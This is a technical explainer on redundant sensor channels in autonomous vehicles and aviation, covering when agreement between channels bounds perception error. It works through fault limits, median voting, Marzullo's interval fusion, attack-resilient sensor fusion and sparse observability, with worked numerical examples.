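# When agreement between redundant perception channels guarantees bounded error

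## What it means to infer accuracy from agreement

Redundant perception means estimating one physical quantity in several ways at once. Designers of cars, aircraft and robots use it because any single sensor can go wrong. For example, direct sunlight may blind a camera while the radar next to it keeps measuring range. Comparing the estimates is easy and doesn't require knowing the true value. Concluding that matching estimates are accurate is sometimes justified, but never by the match alone.

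Suppose a car measures the distance to an obstacle in two ways. A neural network estimates it from camera images, and a separate program estimates it from lidar, a sensor that times the reflections of laser pulses. Both report an obstacle 30 m ahead. Engineers have proved that the car will stop in time if the distance reaching the controller (the software that decides when to brake) is wrong by at most 1 m. Do the two matching reports justify assuming that the error is that small?

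### The terms

A *channel* is a complete path from sensing to an estimate of the quantity of interest, including any neural network in it. The car has a camera channel and a lidar channel. The *nominal error bound*, η, is the largest error a channel makes when working as specified, which we take to be 0.5 m for both. A *faulty channel* is one whose error exceeds η on the current input.

The *agreement tolerance*, δ, is the largest difference between two estimates that still counts as agreement. Two working channels can differ by up to 2η, if one reads half a metre long and the other half a metre short, so a tolerance below 1 m would sometimes cause a false alarm. Here δ is 1 m. The *required error bound*, ε, is the largest perception error for which the whole system's safety proof holds, which is also 1 m. The *fault limit*, f, is the assumed maximum number of channels faulty at the same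 time.

A channel can be "faulty" here even when all its parts work. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) uses the word in the same broad way, to include a neural network that runs with no error in its code or hardware but gives a wrong answer on an input unlike its training data. If the obstacle is 30 m away and the camera channel reports 35 m because the network has misjudged an odd-looking trailer, the channel is faulty at that moment, but it may not be a second later, on a clearer image. The car industry covers such faults in a separate standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), which deals with hazards from inadequate specification or performance.

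### Why a safety proof needs an error bound

Nobody knows how to prove a whole self-driving system safe all at once, so engineers usually use *assume-guarantee* reasoning. They prove that each component works correctly provided the other components meet stated conditions, then show that the others do meet them. The condition that perception must meet is the error bound.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, applied the method to an aeroplane that steers itself along a taxiway by camera. They split the system in two. One half, M₁, holds the controller and the physics of the aeroplane; the other, M₂, holds the camera and the neural network. They write ⟨A, M, P⟩ for the claim that any system that contains M and satisfies assumption A also has property P, such as staying on the taxiway. The simplest rule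 is then

⟨A, M₁, P⟩ and ⟨true, M₂, A⟩ together imply ⟨true, M₁ ∥ M₂, P⟩,

where M₁ ∥ M₂ is the two halves running together and "true" means no assumption at all. For the car, the first premise is that it stops in time if the distance error is at most 1 m. The second is that sensors and networks really do keep the error within 1 m.

Standard tools can handle the first premise. Păsăreanu and colleagues call a formal check of the second infeasible, because the network is too complex and nobody can model the camera and its surroundings precisely. The error can't be measured directly during operation either, because that would require the true position, which the aeroplane needs the network to estimate. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, describe the same gap in adaptive cruise control, where the networks that estimate lane position and the distance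 to the car in front come with no error specification. Their remedy builds on perception contracts, which specify the outputs that perception may return in each true state. Agreement between channels is attractive because a car could check it on the road, and it looks like a substitute for the missing premise.

The size of an error bound matters as well as its existence, because other components need a safety margin to match it. In a driving example in *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026), the vehicle follows a speed command only to within a fixed error, so the supervising component has to keep its commands below the safe limit by that amount. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, designed controllers that stay safe under a known amount of measurement error, and used the design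 to work out how much error a learned perception module may make. A figure like ε = 1 m comes from this kind of calculation, so it describes the error the controller can tolerate, not the camera's actual error.

Published proofs are often vague on this point. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on control, verification and run-time monitoring. Safety was the most common guarantee, at 27% of guarantee labels. Assumptions about sensing and perception made up only 8.5% of assumption labels, compared with 53.8% for assumptions about the mathematical model. Li and colleagues point out that a theorem is true only of the model unless its assumptions hold in the deployed system.

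### Detection, identification, masking and certification

Engineers use redundant channels for four purposes, and it is easy to mistake an argument that the channels serve one purpose for an argument that they serve another.

*Detection* means establishing that at least one channel is faulty. If the camera channel reports 30 m and the lidar channel reports 38 m, at least one of them is faulty, because two working channels can't differ by more than 1 m. *Identification* means establishing which channels are faulty, which can't be done from these two readings alone.

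A GPS receiver needs four satellites to fix its position, and many aviation receivers use any extra ones for a consistency check called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, or RAIM. According to the FAA's *Chapter 1. Air Navigation*, the US aviation regulator's guidance for pilots, the receiver needs five satellites to detect a corrupted signal and six to identify the bad satellite and drop it (a barometric altimeter can replace one satellite in either case). The extra satellites aren't always in view. The National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995) estimated that detection would be available about 71% of the time and identification about 38% during an approach to an airport, assuming 21 working satellites, no altimeter and the deliberately degraded civilian signal of the time.

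*Masking* is producing an output with bounded error even though some channels are faulty. If the car has a third channel, a radar, and the three channels read 30, 30.4 and 47 m, a voter that outputs the middle value gives 30.4 m. If at most one channel is faulty, the middle value either comes from a working channel or lies between the values of two working ones, so its error is at most η. The voter does not need to identify the faulty channel. However, Avizienis et al. (2004) note in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* that masking can hide a gradual loss of redundancy until none is left, so practical designs usually add detection.

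*Certification* means establishing that the output's error is within a stated bound, which the safety proof requires. An example from GPS is the position protection level, a distance that the position error will exceed without a warning only with extremely low probability. In the requirements that the National Research Council used for approaches, this distance was 0.3 nautical miles, and the receiver had to detect larger errors with a probability of at least 0.999. Similarly, in robotics, Carlone (2022), in *Estimation Contracts for Outlier-Robust Geometric Perception*, derives conditions on a set of measurements under which an algorithm is guaranteed to return an estimate close to the truth, even when some of the measurements are wildly wrong.

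If both channels are working, they agree, so a disagreement means that at least one is faulty. Detecting faults requires only this implication, but treating agreement as proof of accuracy requires something like the converse, that if the channels agree, they are working. The converse is false in general. In Antonante and colleagues' counterexample for cars, the camera and lidar detectors both miss the same obstacle, and a test that compares their outputs can pass.

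### One pair of outputs, two possible worlds

No test that only compares the two channels' outputs can establish that they are accurate, because accurate and inaccurate channels can produce the same outputs. Both channels output 30 m when the obstacle is 30 m away and they are exactly right, but also when it is 35 m away and they both read 5 m short.

A check that sees only the outputs is a function of those two numbers, and a function gives the same verdict whenever it gets the same numbers. If it accepts (30, 30), it accepts when the obstacle is at 35 m and the error is five times what the proof allows. If it rejects (30, 30), it rejects two perfect channels in perfect agreement, and since there is nothing special about 30, a check built on that principle would reject everything. (An obstacle at 35 m is the mild case, where the car merely brakes early. With the obstacle at 25 m and both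 channels reading 5 m long, the outputs are the same and the car has 5 m less room than the controller allows for.)

A more sophisticated check doesn't solve this problem. A stricter tolerance doesn't help either, since the two outputs already match exactly. A third channel can also read 30, and a recorded history doesn't help if the shared error is a steady offset. Other information, such as a map or the raw images, may separate the two cases, but it can also be wrong, and the same argument then applies to the enlarged set of inputs.

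Lee (2013), in *New Advanced RAIM with Improved Availability for Detecting Constellation-wide Faults*, works out the same argument in the mathematics of GPS. In simplified notation, the receiver measures

r = Gx + n + b,

where r is the list of measured ranges, x the receiver's position and clock offset, G a matrix describing where the satellites are, n ordinary noise and b the errors due to a fault. RAIM looks for ranges that don't fit together. But suppose the errors happen to have the form b = Gc for some displacement c. Then

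r = G(x + c) + n,

which is exactly what a healthy system would produce for a receiver at x + c. The position is wrong by c, c can be as large as you like, and the consistency check sees nothing unusual. The worry is a practical one. Ground control supplies parameters describing the Earth's orientation in space, and a mistake in them could shift every satellite's data in this mutually consistent way. Lee's method does detect such faults, by bringing in a second satellite constellation. It also assumes that a fault affects only one of the two constellations at a time. The extra hardware helps because of that assumption.

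Carlone gives an example closer to driving. A robot with a camera estimates its own motion by tracking points in the image. If a large moving object fills most of the view, most of the tracked points lie on the object and agree closely with one another, and the robot gets its own motion wrong. When bad measurements are in the majority and can take any values, they can agree on any answer.

The same problem occurs outside perception. Rovai (2026), in *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent*, describes a program that compared two public catalogues of objects in Earth orbit. It computed seven published counts twice, once in Python from the source files and once by querying a database built from them, and reported an error if any pair differed. All seven pairs matched, but three of the counts were wrong. The worst was the number of objects on which the catalogues contradict each other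 about whether the object is still in orbit. Both routes gave 932, while a full check of the objects' histories gave 220. The two calculations used different languages and data structures, but they shared the faulty step. Both imported the same list of status codes and treated any code missing from it, including "docked" and "exploded", as meaning "in orbit". *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) makes the same point about software tests: a program passes its tests if both come from the same misreading of what the customer wanted.

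### What has to come from outside

So the engineers need a premise that rules out the 35 m case or makes it very improbable, and they can't get it from the outputs. Two such premises are common.

One such assumption is that at most f channels are faulty. With f = 1 for the car, the 35 m case is excluded because it requires two faulty channels. At least one of the two reports of 30 m must then be within 0.5 m of the truth, which puts the obstacle between 29.5 and 30.5 m, well within ε. Theorems extend this to more channels and to sensors that each observe only part of the state. For linear observations, *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (2021) reports that a system can recover the state despite f faulty sensors out of n if and only if any n − 2f of the sensors would be enough to determine it.

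The other is failure independence, which means that one channel being faulty doesn't change the probability that another is. If each channel is faulty on one input in a thousand, independence makes both faulty on one input in a million. If instead fog causes every fault and always affects both channels, both are faulty on one input in a thousand, even though each channel's own fault rate is the same. Independence by itself gives a probability rather than a bound, and calculating that probability requires the fault rates.

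Avizienis et al. treat these premises as part of the design. A system tolerates the faults its designers assumed, to the extent that faults arise and take effect independently in its redundant parts. Identical channels may be good enough against random hardware wear, but they don't protect against a design mistake present in every copy. Faults with a common cause usually produce similar errors, which are the hardest to detect by comparing channels.

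Aviation supports these premises with figures from outside the receiver. Older RAIM receivers have assumptions about GPS fault rates fixed in their software, while the newer design in the EU-U.S. ARAIM Technical Subgroup's *Milestone 2 Report* (2015) lets a ground system send updated rates, based on the satellite operators' commitments and service history. The rates have to include whole-constellation faults, such as the one in April 2014, when most of the satellites in the Russian GLONASS system were faulty at once. Learned perception has no operator with decades of records, so the evidence has to come from experiments on whether separately built systems fail on the same inputs, from accident reports, and from driving data. All of these can provide evidence about independence, but simultaneous faults are rare enough that counting them directly takes a great deal of data.

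A fault limit is harder to support by counting, because it is a claim about every input the car will ever receive. No number of uneventful miles can prove it, since a single later case with too many faulty channels would refute it. An analysis of what the channels share is better evidence. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists some possible shared causes of error, including software that freezes or delays the data before the comparison and calibration errors that displace measurements while every sensor still appears healthy. Deliberate interference is another possible cause. The FAA warns pilots that RAIM is only partially effective against false GPS signals, and someone who controls several channels can choose errors that match.

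## Guarantees that rest on a limit to the number of faulty channels

If the car's designers assume that at most f channels are faulty at the same time, they can work out exactly what agreement guarantees with a few lines of arithmetic. Surprisingly, three channels that all agree can leave more uncertainty than two that agree and a third that is metres off. Justifying the value of f is harder than doing the arithmetic.

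### When f + 1 channels agree

Let x be the true distance to the obstacle and x₁, x₂ and so on the channels' estimates. Suppose that f + 1 channels agree, meaning that every two of them differ by at most δ. Only f channels can be faulty, so at least one member of this group is working. Call it channel g. Its error is at most η, and any other channel i in the group is within δ of it, so

|xᵢ − x| ≤ |xᵢ − x_g| + |x_g − x| ≤ δ + η.

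Every channel in the group therefore has an error of at most η + δ. Applying this bound doesn't require knowing which channel is g or how many of the others are faulty.

In the car, f = 1, so two agreeing channels are enough. With η = 0.5 m and δ = 1 m, each estimate is within 1.5 m of the truth, but the safety proof requires an error of at most 1 m. The 1.5 m bound can't be tightened, because an error of that size can occur. If the obstacle is at 30 m, a working lidar channel may read 30.5 m while a faulty camera channel reads 31.5 m, and the two still agree. A controller that took its distance from the camera alone would then violate the proof's assumption, even though the reading had passed the check.

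The midpoint of the two estimates has a smaller error bound. It lies within δ/2 of both estimates, including the one from the working channel, so its error is at most η + δ/2. This is exactly 1 m, which is just good enough. For a larger group, the midpoint of the highest and lowest estimates has the same bound.

Choosing a smaller tolerance δ tightens the bound. With δ = 0.4 m, the midpoint would be within 0.7 m of the truth. But a tolerance below 2η sometimes causes false alarms. Designers can avoid them altogether by setting δ = 2η, which gives a bound of 3η for any one agreeing channel and 2η for the midpoint. On a particular reading, the car can get a tighter bound by replacing δ with the actual difference between the channels. If the two channels are 0.2 m apart, the midpoint is within 0.6 m of the truth.

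If up to f channels can be faulty, the guarantee requires at least f + 1 channels to agree. If only f agree, all of them may be faulty, and the distance they agree on can be wrong by any amount. The guarantee also doesn't hold when the agreement check fails, so the car needs a fallback, such as slowing down.

### The median does not need agreement

With 2f + 1 channels that each report a single number, designers can drop the comparison and output the median. The voter that outputs the middle of three readings is the f = 1 case. At least f + 1 readings, including the median itself, are at or above the median. At most f of those come from faulty channels, so at least one comes from a working channel. That reading is at most x + η, so the median is too. The same argument applied to the readings at or below the median shows that it is at least x − η.

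The median limits the error that one faulty channel can cause, however much the channels disagree. *On Precision Bound of Distributed Fault-Tolerant Sensor Fusion Algorithms*, by Ao, Wang and colleagues, points out that a single faulty input can move an average without limit. For readings of 30.1, 30.3 and 34.0 m, the median is 30.3 m and the average is about 31.5 m. If the third channel read 340 m, the median would stay the same, but the average would rise to about 133 m.

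The proof for the median relies on the fault limit, not on agreement between channels. Without that limit, the median gives little protection against error. If two channels both read 35 m and the third correctly reads 30 m, the median is 35 m.

Between f + 1 and 2f channels, the system can detect dangerous faults but can't always mask them. Suppose f = 2 and there are four channels, two reading 30 m and two reading 40 m. The disagreement shows that at least one channel is faulty, but either pair could be the working one. Any single output will be at least 5 m from one of the two readings, and this error grows without limit as the pairs move further apart. Other sets of readings do allow the faults to be masked. If the four channels read 30.1, 30.2, 30.3 and 50 m, then f + 1 channels agree, so at least one of those three is working. With more channels, the pattern of passed and failed comparisons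 can also narrow down which ones are faulty.

A faulty channel may go undetected if its error is small. A camera that is 0.8 m off can still agree with the lidar, but the bounds above already allow for such errors.

### Marzullo's interval method

The median uses only the order of the readings. *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990) gives a method that also uses each sensor's accuracy and works when some sensors are more accurate than others. Each sensor reports an interval instead of a number. In the car, where η is 0.5 m, a channel that reads 30.1 m reports [29.6, 30.6]. If the channel is working, the true distance lies in that interval.

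If at most f of the n channels are faulty, at least n − f intervals contain the true distance. So any value that lies in fewer than n − f intervals can't be the true one. The method returns the interval from the smallest value that lies in at least n − f of the intervals to the largest. A program can find it in four steps:

1. Sort the ends of all the intervals in ascending order.
2. Go up the list with a count that starts at zero, adding one at each lower end and subtracting one on passing each upper end.
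3. Take the first value at which the count reaches n − f as the lower end of the result.
4. Do the same from the top down to find the upper end.

For readings of 30.1, 30.3 and 34.0 m, the intervals are [29.6, 30.6], [29.8, 30.8] and [33.5, 34.5]. If f = 1, the number of intervals containing the current point must reach two. Going up, it reaches two at 29.8. Going down, it rises to one at 34.5, drops to zero below 33.5, rises to one again at 30.8 and reaches two at 30.6. The result is [29.8, 30.6].

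Marzullo left implicit the proof that his fusion interval always contains the true value x. Rushby (2002) wrote it out in *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval*. Every working channel's interval contains x, and at least n − f channels are working, so x lies in at least n − f intervals. The fusion interval runs from the smallest value that lies in at least n − f intervals to the largest, so it contains x. This holds for any f below n, even when most of the channels are faulty.

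Rushby also checked the main steps of the argument in PVS, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs. The PVS version includes an axiom, called "max_faults", that at most f sensors are faulty, and another that a working sensor's interval contains the actual value. The check leaves little doubt that those steps are correct, but PVS accepts axioms without proof, so both axioms have to be justified separately before the result can be applied to a real car.

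The table gives the result for two sets of three readings and each possible fault limit, with η = 0.5 m throughout.

| Fault limit | Readings 30.1, 30.3, 34.0 m | Readings 30.1, 30.3, 30.2 m |
|---|---|---|
| f = 0 | no value is possible | [29.8, 30.6] |
| f = 1 | [29.8, 30.6] | [29.7, 30.7] |
| f = 2 | [29.6, 34.5] | [29.6, 30.8] |
| f = 3 | no bound | no bound |

With f = 1, the three readings that agree give an interval 1 m wide, while the set with an obvious outlier gives one only 0.8 m wide. The second interval is narrower because the outlier accounts for the one fault allowed. If the channel reading 34.0 m is faulty, both of the others must be working, and the true value lies where their intervals overlap. When all three agree, any one of them could still be faulty, so the interval has to cover each possibility. In Marzullo's general version, when n = 2f + 1, the result can't be narrower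 than the most accurate sensor's interval unless some sensor is detectably faulty.

Each column also shows how much the answer depends on f. The readings 30.1, 30.3 and 34.0 m place the obstacle within an interval of 0.8 m if f = 1 and 4.9 m if f = 2. If f = 3, all the channels may be faulty, so the readings do not limit where the obstacle could be.

The interval [29.6, 34.5] contains values that can't be right, such as 32 m, which no channel supports. Marzullo keeps them so that the controller always receives a single interval. The controller's specification may have to change to handle an interval. In Marzullo's example, a relief valve must open when the pressure in a vessel exceeds a ceiling. If the program has only an interval for the pressure, the safe rule is to open the valve whenever any value in the interval exceeds the ceiling, although this will sometimes open it unnecessarily.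 Similarly, the car would brake for the nearest distance in the interval. That can keep it safe even when the interval is wide, provided that stopping early is harmless.

The method is still in use. For example, *CRSF* (2026), which deals with sensors that keep their readings private, evaluates five fusion methods of this kind on 3 to 261 sensors emulated in software.

### How wide the interval can get

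An interval that must contain the truth isn't much use if it is 300 m wide. Marzullo proved that if fewer than half the channels are faulty, the result is no wider than the (2f + 1)th narrowest reported interval. With three channels and f = 1, this is the widest of the three. All the car's intervals are 1 m wide, so the result is at most 1 m wide.

The bound is less helpful when channels report their own uncertainty, as some neural networks do. A faulty channel can then report a huge interval, and the bound may be the width of that interval, which is why Rushby calls the result "not particularly helpful". If fewer than a third of the channels are faulty, this problem does not arise, because the result is no wider than the (f + 1)th narrowest interval among the working channels.

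When f is at least a third of n but less than half, *Attack-Resilient Sensor Fusion* (Ivanov, Pajic and Lee, 2014) shows that the fused interval is no wider than the combined width of the two widest intervals from working channels. Each end of the fused interval lies in at least n − f intervals, which is more than f, so at least one of them comes from a working channel. All the working intervals contain the true value, so any two of them together span no more than their combined width. Suppose two working channels report [29.5, 30.5] and [30.4, 31.4] in metres, while a third has lost track of the obstacle and reports [0, 100]. With f = 1, the fused interval is [29.5, 31.4]. It is 1.9 m wide, nearly twice the width of either working interval but much narrower than the faulty one.

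Once half or more of the channels may be faulty, the interval's width has no limit. In the example with f = 2, changing the third reading from 34 m to 340 m makes the interval run from 29.6 m to 340.5 m. The interval still contains the true value as long as no more than f channels are faulty, because Rushby's proof covers every f below n. Ivanov and colleagues say the interval may fail to contain the true value in this case, but this seems to be a mistake.

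### A small change that makes the output jump

Suppose f = 1, two channels read 30.0 and 30.9 m, and the third reading falls steadily from 34 m. At first the third channel is plainly the faulty one, and the result is [30.4, 30.5], where the other two intervals overlap. The result stays the same until the third reading reaches 31.9 m. The third channel's interval is then [31.4, 32.4], which touches the second channel's interval at 31.4. Because 31.4 now lies in two intervals, the result jumps to [30.4, 31.4], so a change of a centimetre in one reading makes it ten times as wide.

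The jump is logically correct, because the first channel might now be the faulty one. But Rushby warns that a jump like this could reach the actuators as a "thump" and affect the safety of the machine.

Leslie Lamport noticed the problem in the 1980s while working on synchronising computer clocks. He wanted a method that satisfied a Lipschitz condition, which roughly means that small changes in the inputs cause only correspondingly small changes in the output. He knew of no simple one that did better than a type of averaging that ignores the widths of the intervals. Schmid and Schossmaier (2001) found one in *How to reconcile fault-tolerant interval intersection with the Lipschitz condition*. Their rule takes the (f + 1)th largest lower end and the (f + 1)th smallest upper end. In the example, it gives [30.4, 31.4] both before and after the third reading passes 31.9 m, so the output doesn't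 jump.

Their interval always contains Marzullo's, so it also contains the truth. They proved that no method satisfying the condition can return a narrower interval that always contains the truth. For 2f + 1 channels with intervals of equal width, the centre of their interval is the median. So the median is a sensible choice for the car after all, and it also changes smoothly.

The median varies more smoothly than the midpoint of Marzullo's interval, but it is less accurate here. Before the jump, Marzullo's interval places the obstacle between 30.4 and 30.5 m, so its midpoint is at most 5 cm out. The median, 30.9 m, is between 40 and 50 cm out. That error is still within η, but the median does not use the information provided by the outlier. Schmid and Schossmaier themselves point out that the midpoint of Marzullo's interval has the smallest worst-case error.

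If two computers in the car each combine the readings, a faulty channel may send 28 m to one and 35 m to the other. In Schmid and Schossmaier's analysis, keeping the two results close together despite f such faults takes 3f + 1 channels, compared with 2f + 1 if a faulty channel errs in the same direction on both computers. Ao and colleagues call how closely the computers' results match *precision* and how close they are to the truth *accuracy*. Two computers that receive the same wrong readings can have perfect precision but poor accuracy.

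### Positions and other quantities with several dimensions

A channel may report an obstacle's position as well as its distance, using a rectangle on the road or a box in space. *Masking Failures of Multidimensional Sensors* (Chew and Marzullo, 1991) extends the method to such reports. For boxes in d dimensions, it takes 2df + 1 channels to tolerate f faulty ones and guarantee a result no larger than at least one of the original reports. Tolerating one fault in three dimensions therefore takes seven channels.

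The number is so high because a box in d dimensions has 2d faces. Each face of the result passes through a point that lies in at least n − f of the n reported boxes, so at most f boxes miss that point. Across all the faces, at most 2df boxes miss at least one of these points. With 2df + 1 boxes, at least one contains all the points and therefore the whole result. Only d + 1 points are needed to determine a sphere, so spheres need (d + 1)f + 1 channels, or five in this case.

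If all the boxes have the same size and orientation, 2f + 1 channels are enough in any number of dimensions, because each coordinate is then a separate one-dimensional problem with equal widths. With three channels that have the same error bound η, the car can take the median east–west position and the median north–south position, and each will be within η of the true value. The combined point may differ from every channel's report, and its straight-line error can be as large as η√2.

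These guarantees assume that the channels measure the same obstacle. If the camera reports a cyclist and the lidar reports a parked van behind the cyclist, the software has to match reports to obstacles correctly before combining them, and the theorems don't cover matching errors.

### When an attacker chooses the faulty readings

The proofs allow a faulty channel to report anything, so they cover malicious errors as well as accidental ones. An attacker can choose the worst readings the rules permit. Ivanov and colleagues studied an attacker who knows that the system uses Marzullo's method and tries to make the result as wide as possible without being detected. The system discards any interval that doesn't overlap the result, so the attacker's false intervals must overlap it.

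They found that taking over the least accurate sensors leaves the widest possible result the same as with no attack. Losing the accurate sensors does the most damage, because the remaining ones leave more uncertainty. If all the channels have the same error bound, as in the car, any channel counts among the least accurate, so an attack within the fault limit can't make the widest possible result any wider.

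The order in which the sensors report also matters. On many vehicles, all the components can read the messages on a shared network, so an attacker who reports last can see the other readings first. Ivanov and colleagues simulated three LandShark robots driving in line at 10 mph, each with four speed sensors. The intervals were 0.2 mph wide for each of the two wheel encoders, 1 mph for GPS and 2 mph for a camera. One sensor at a time was under attack. When the least accurate sensors reported first, the top of the combined interval exceeded a limit of 10.5 mph in 17.4% of runs. This happened in 5.7% of runs when the order was random, and in none when the most accurate sensors reported first. These percentages measure how often the interval crossed the limit, which triggers a safety override, not how often a robot went too fast.

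*Attack-resilient sensor fusion for safety-critical cyber-physical systems* (Ivanov, Pajic and Lee, 2016) also uses earlier measurements. This never makes the result less precise and can make it considerably more precise.

### Sensors that each see part of the picture

So far every channel has measured the whole quantity. Often none does. A car may need both the distance to the vehicle ahead and the speed at which the gap is closing, while some of its sensors measure only the speed. Control engineers describe this kind of system by a state x(k) at each time step k and the equations

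x(k + 1) = A x(k), yᵢ(k) = Cᵢ x(k) + eᵢ(k),

where the matrix A describes how the state changes, Cᵢ what sensor i sees of it, and eᵢ the error that a fault or an attacker adds, which is zero for a working sensor. The system is *observable* if the measurements over time determine the state. It is *s-sparse observable* if it stays observable after the removal of any s sensors.

*Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013) uses this idea to show when the state can be recovered even though up to s sensors are wrong. The system must be 2s-sparse observable, meaning that the remaining sensors still determine the state after any 2s are removed. This is the earlier n − 2f rule for linear observations, applied to measurements over time. Suppose two different states could both explain the measurements, each with at most s faulty sensors. Then at most 2s sensors are faulty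 under at least one of the explanations. The rest work correctly under both, so they would have produced the same measurements from either state. This is impossible if those remaining sensors determine the state.

The converse follows from the same two-worlds argument. Suppose that removing some set of 2s sensors leaves the others unable to distinguish state x from state x′. If the true state is x, an attacker who controls half of those 2s sensors can make them report what x′ would produce. The data would be the same if the true state were x′ and the attacker made the other half report what x would produce.

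If every sensor can determine the state alone, the condition reduces to having at least 2s + 1 sensors, the same number as for the median. Otherwise, 2s + 1 sensors may not be enough. Suppose a car has three range sensors and two that measure only the closing speed. The range sensors can also determine the closing speed from measurements over time, but the speed sensors can't determine the range. With these five sensors, the car can tolerate only one fault, not two, because removing four sensors could leave only a speed sensor. The three range sensors alone could also tolerate one fault, so adding the speed sensors doesn't raise the number.

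Checking the condition requires testing every set of 2s sensors that might be missing, which is 38,760 sets for 20 sensors and s = 3. According to *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015), the condition is necessary and sufficient for exact recovery when there is no noise, and it can be interpreted using the theory of error-correcting codes. *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) proves the same condition for a class of nonlinear systems. In *Resilience in Collaborative Optimization*, Gupta and Vaidya (2020) found a closely related condition for a different problem, where several computers jointly minimise an objective function and some of them send false information.

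Systems with fewer spare sensors can still sometimes recover the state. The method in *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) collects several candidate estimates of the state and looks for ones that coincide. It succeeds unless the attacker can make enough wrong estimates coincide, so it relies on agreement and on a further assumption about what the attacker can do.

### Where a value of f could come from

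Someone still has to justify the axiom that Rushby called "max_faults", which limits the number of faulty channels. For hardware, the usual argument for f = 1 is that parts rarely break, that separate wiring and power supplies keep one breakage from causing another, and that somebody will repair the first before the second happens. Little of this applies to a neural network that misjudges a scene. Its fault lasts only while the difficult scene is in view, so there is nothing to repair, and every other channel is looking at the same scene and may misjudge it too.

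The choice of f also depends on η, because a channel counts as faulty whenever its error exceeds η. For the LandShark's GPS and camera, Ivanov and colleagues set the error bounds by driving the robot in the open and recording the largest deviations from its actual speed. These bounds are a reasonable start, but a tunnel or a low sun could produce larger errors, and each would count towards f. A larger η would make faults rarer and f easier to defend. The two-channel car cannot use a larger η, because the midpoint's bound of 2η already equals the 1 m that the safety proof allows. Three channels and a median would allow η to rise to 1 m.

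*Security of Cyber-Physical Systems in the Presence of Transient Sensor Faults* (Park, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) is one of the more serious attempts to base such limits on evidence. Park and colleagues describe each sensor by an error bound and by the largest number of readings that may exceed it in any window of a given length. Some manufacturers now publish these figures, and Park and colleagues estimate them from training data for other sensors. The figures limit each sensor's faults over time, but not how many sensors are faulty at once. If three sensors may each give one bad reading in a hundred, all three may do so at the same moment. Park and colleagues therefore calculate for how many rounds the combined result could lose its guarantee, and add a filter that restores a bounded interval.

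Marzullo notes that when faults come and go, the limit f has to cover every sensor that is faulty at any time while the system is collecting its readings. Suppose the camera channel is wrong for an instant and the lidar channel is wrong a twentieth of a second later. They are never faulty at the same time, but if the software reads each channel while it is wrong, it gets two bad readings, and f = 1 is too low.

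If the limit is wrong, the output may not show it. Suppose an obstacle is at 30 m, two camera networks read 35.0 and 35.2 m, and the lidar correctly reads 30.0 m. With f = 1, Marzullo's method returns [34.7, 35.5], which looks precise, and identifies the lidar as the faulty channel. Aviation has had accidents in which two wrong sensors outvoted a correct one. The readings can never confirm a fault limit, but they can sometimes refute one. If no two of the three intervals overlap, for example, at least two channels must be faulty.

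Spare channels give some protection against choosing f too low. Schmid and Schossmaier found that if more than f channels are faulty but most still work, their method's result, if not empty, lies inside the interval of some working channel, although it may not contain the true value. With five channels, η = 0.5 m and f = 1, any value in the result is still within 1 m of the true value when two channels are faulty. Three channels with two faults don't have this protection, because the working channels are no longer in the majority.

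Chew and Marzullo call the fault limit a very weak failure model, and contrast it with the usual practice of giving each sensor's error a probability distribution, which they think may assume too much. The limit assumes nothing about the size or pattern of the errors, but it makes a strong assumption about their number, which nobody knows for learned perception. Marzullo's original method also requires sensors that fail independently, and he concedes that a set of them may be difficult to construct.

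*SCORE* (2026), a method for flying drones in enclosed spaces with poor visibility, does not rely on a limit to the number of faulty sensors. It gives each sensor a statistical margin of error, calculated from calibration data, and where several sensors cover the same small cell of space, it uses the most cautious of their estimates. The margin is reliable only to the extent that the calibration data match the flight. In the method's tests, two or more sensors covered the same cell in only 0.5 to 5% of the band of space under study, which limits how often sensors can be compared in practice.

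Designers who can't defend a fixed f can still use the theorems to reason about probabilities. Each bound holds whenever at most f channels are faulty, so the probability that an output passes the check but its error exceeds the bound is at most the probability that more than f channels are faulty at once. For the two-channel car with f = 1, this is the probability that the camera and lidar channels are both faulty on the same input. Designers can try to estimate it, but, as in the fog example, they can't calculate it from the two separate fault rates alone.

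## What passed and failed comparisons reveal about which channels are faulty

A car with several channels can run several comparisons, and the pattern of passes and failures gives more information than any single result. In the 1960s, computer engineers worked out how to interpret such patterns for machines whose parts tested one another. Identifying the faulty parts takes many parts and many tests. Two parts can be enough to conclude that nothing is faulty when every test passes, but this requires an assumption about the tests that is hard to meet in perception.

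### Units that test one another

*On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems* (Preparata, Metze and Chien, 1966) models a computer as n units that test one another. A working unit always returns the right verdict, but a faulty unit may return either verdict, whatever the state of the unit it tests. The *syndrome* is the complete list of verdicts, and the task is to work out from it which units are faulty.

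Their example is a ring of five units, in which each unit tests the next and unit 5 tests unit 1. The table shows the possible verdicts for two sets of faults.

| Test | Only unit 1 faulty | Units 1 and 2 faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 tests 2 | pass or fail | pass or fail |
| 2 tests 3 | pass | pass or fail |
| 3 tests 4 | pass | pass |
| 4 tests 5 | pass | pass |
| 5 tests 1 | fail | fail |

Suppose the verdicts are fail, pass, pass, pass, fail. If at most one unit is faulty, it must be unit 1, because a single fault anywhere else would put the failures in different places. If up to two units may be faulty, unit 2 could be faulty as well, since a faulty unit 2 can still return the right verdict on unit 3. The ring can therefore identify one fault but not two.

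Unit 1 is faulty under either interpretation of the results, so a technician could replace it and run the tests again. Preparata and colleagues called this sequential diagnosis and showed that it works for two faults in the ring. A moving car can't replace a sensor, so it has to identify every faulty unit from one set of results.

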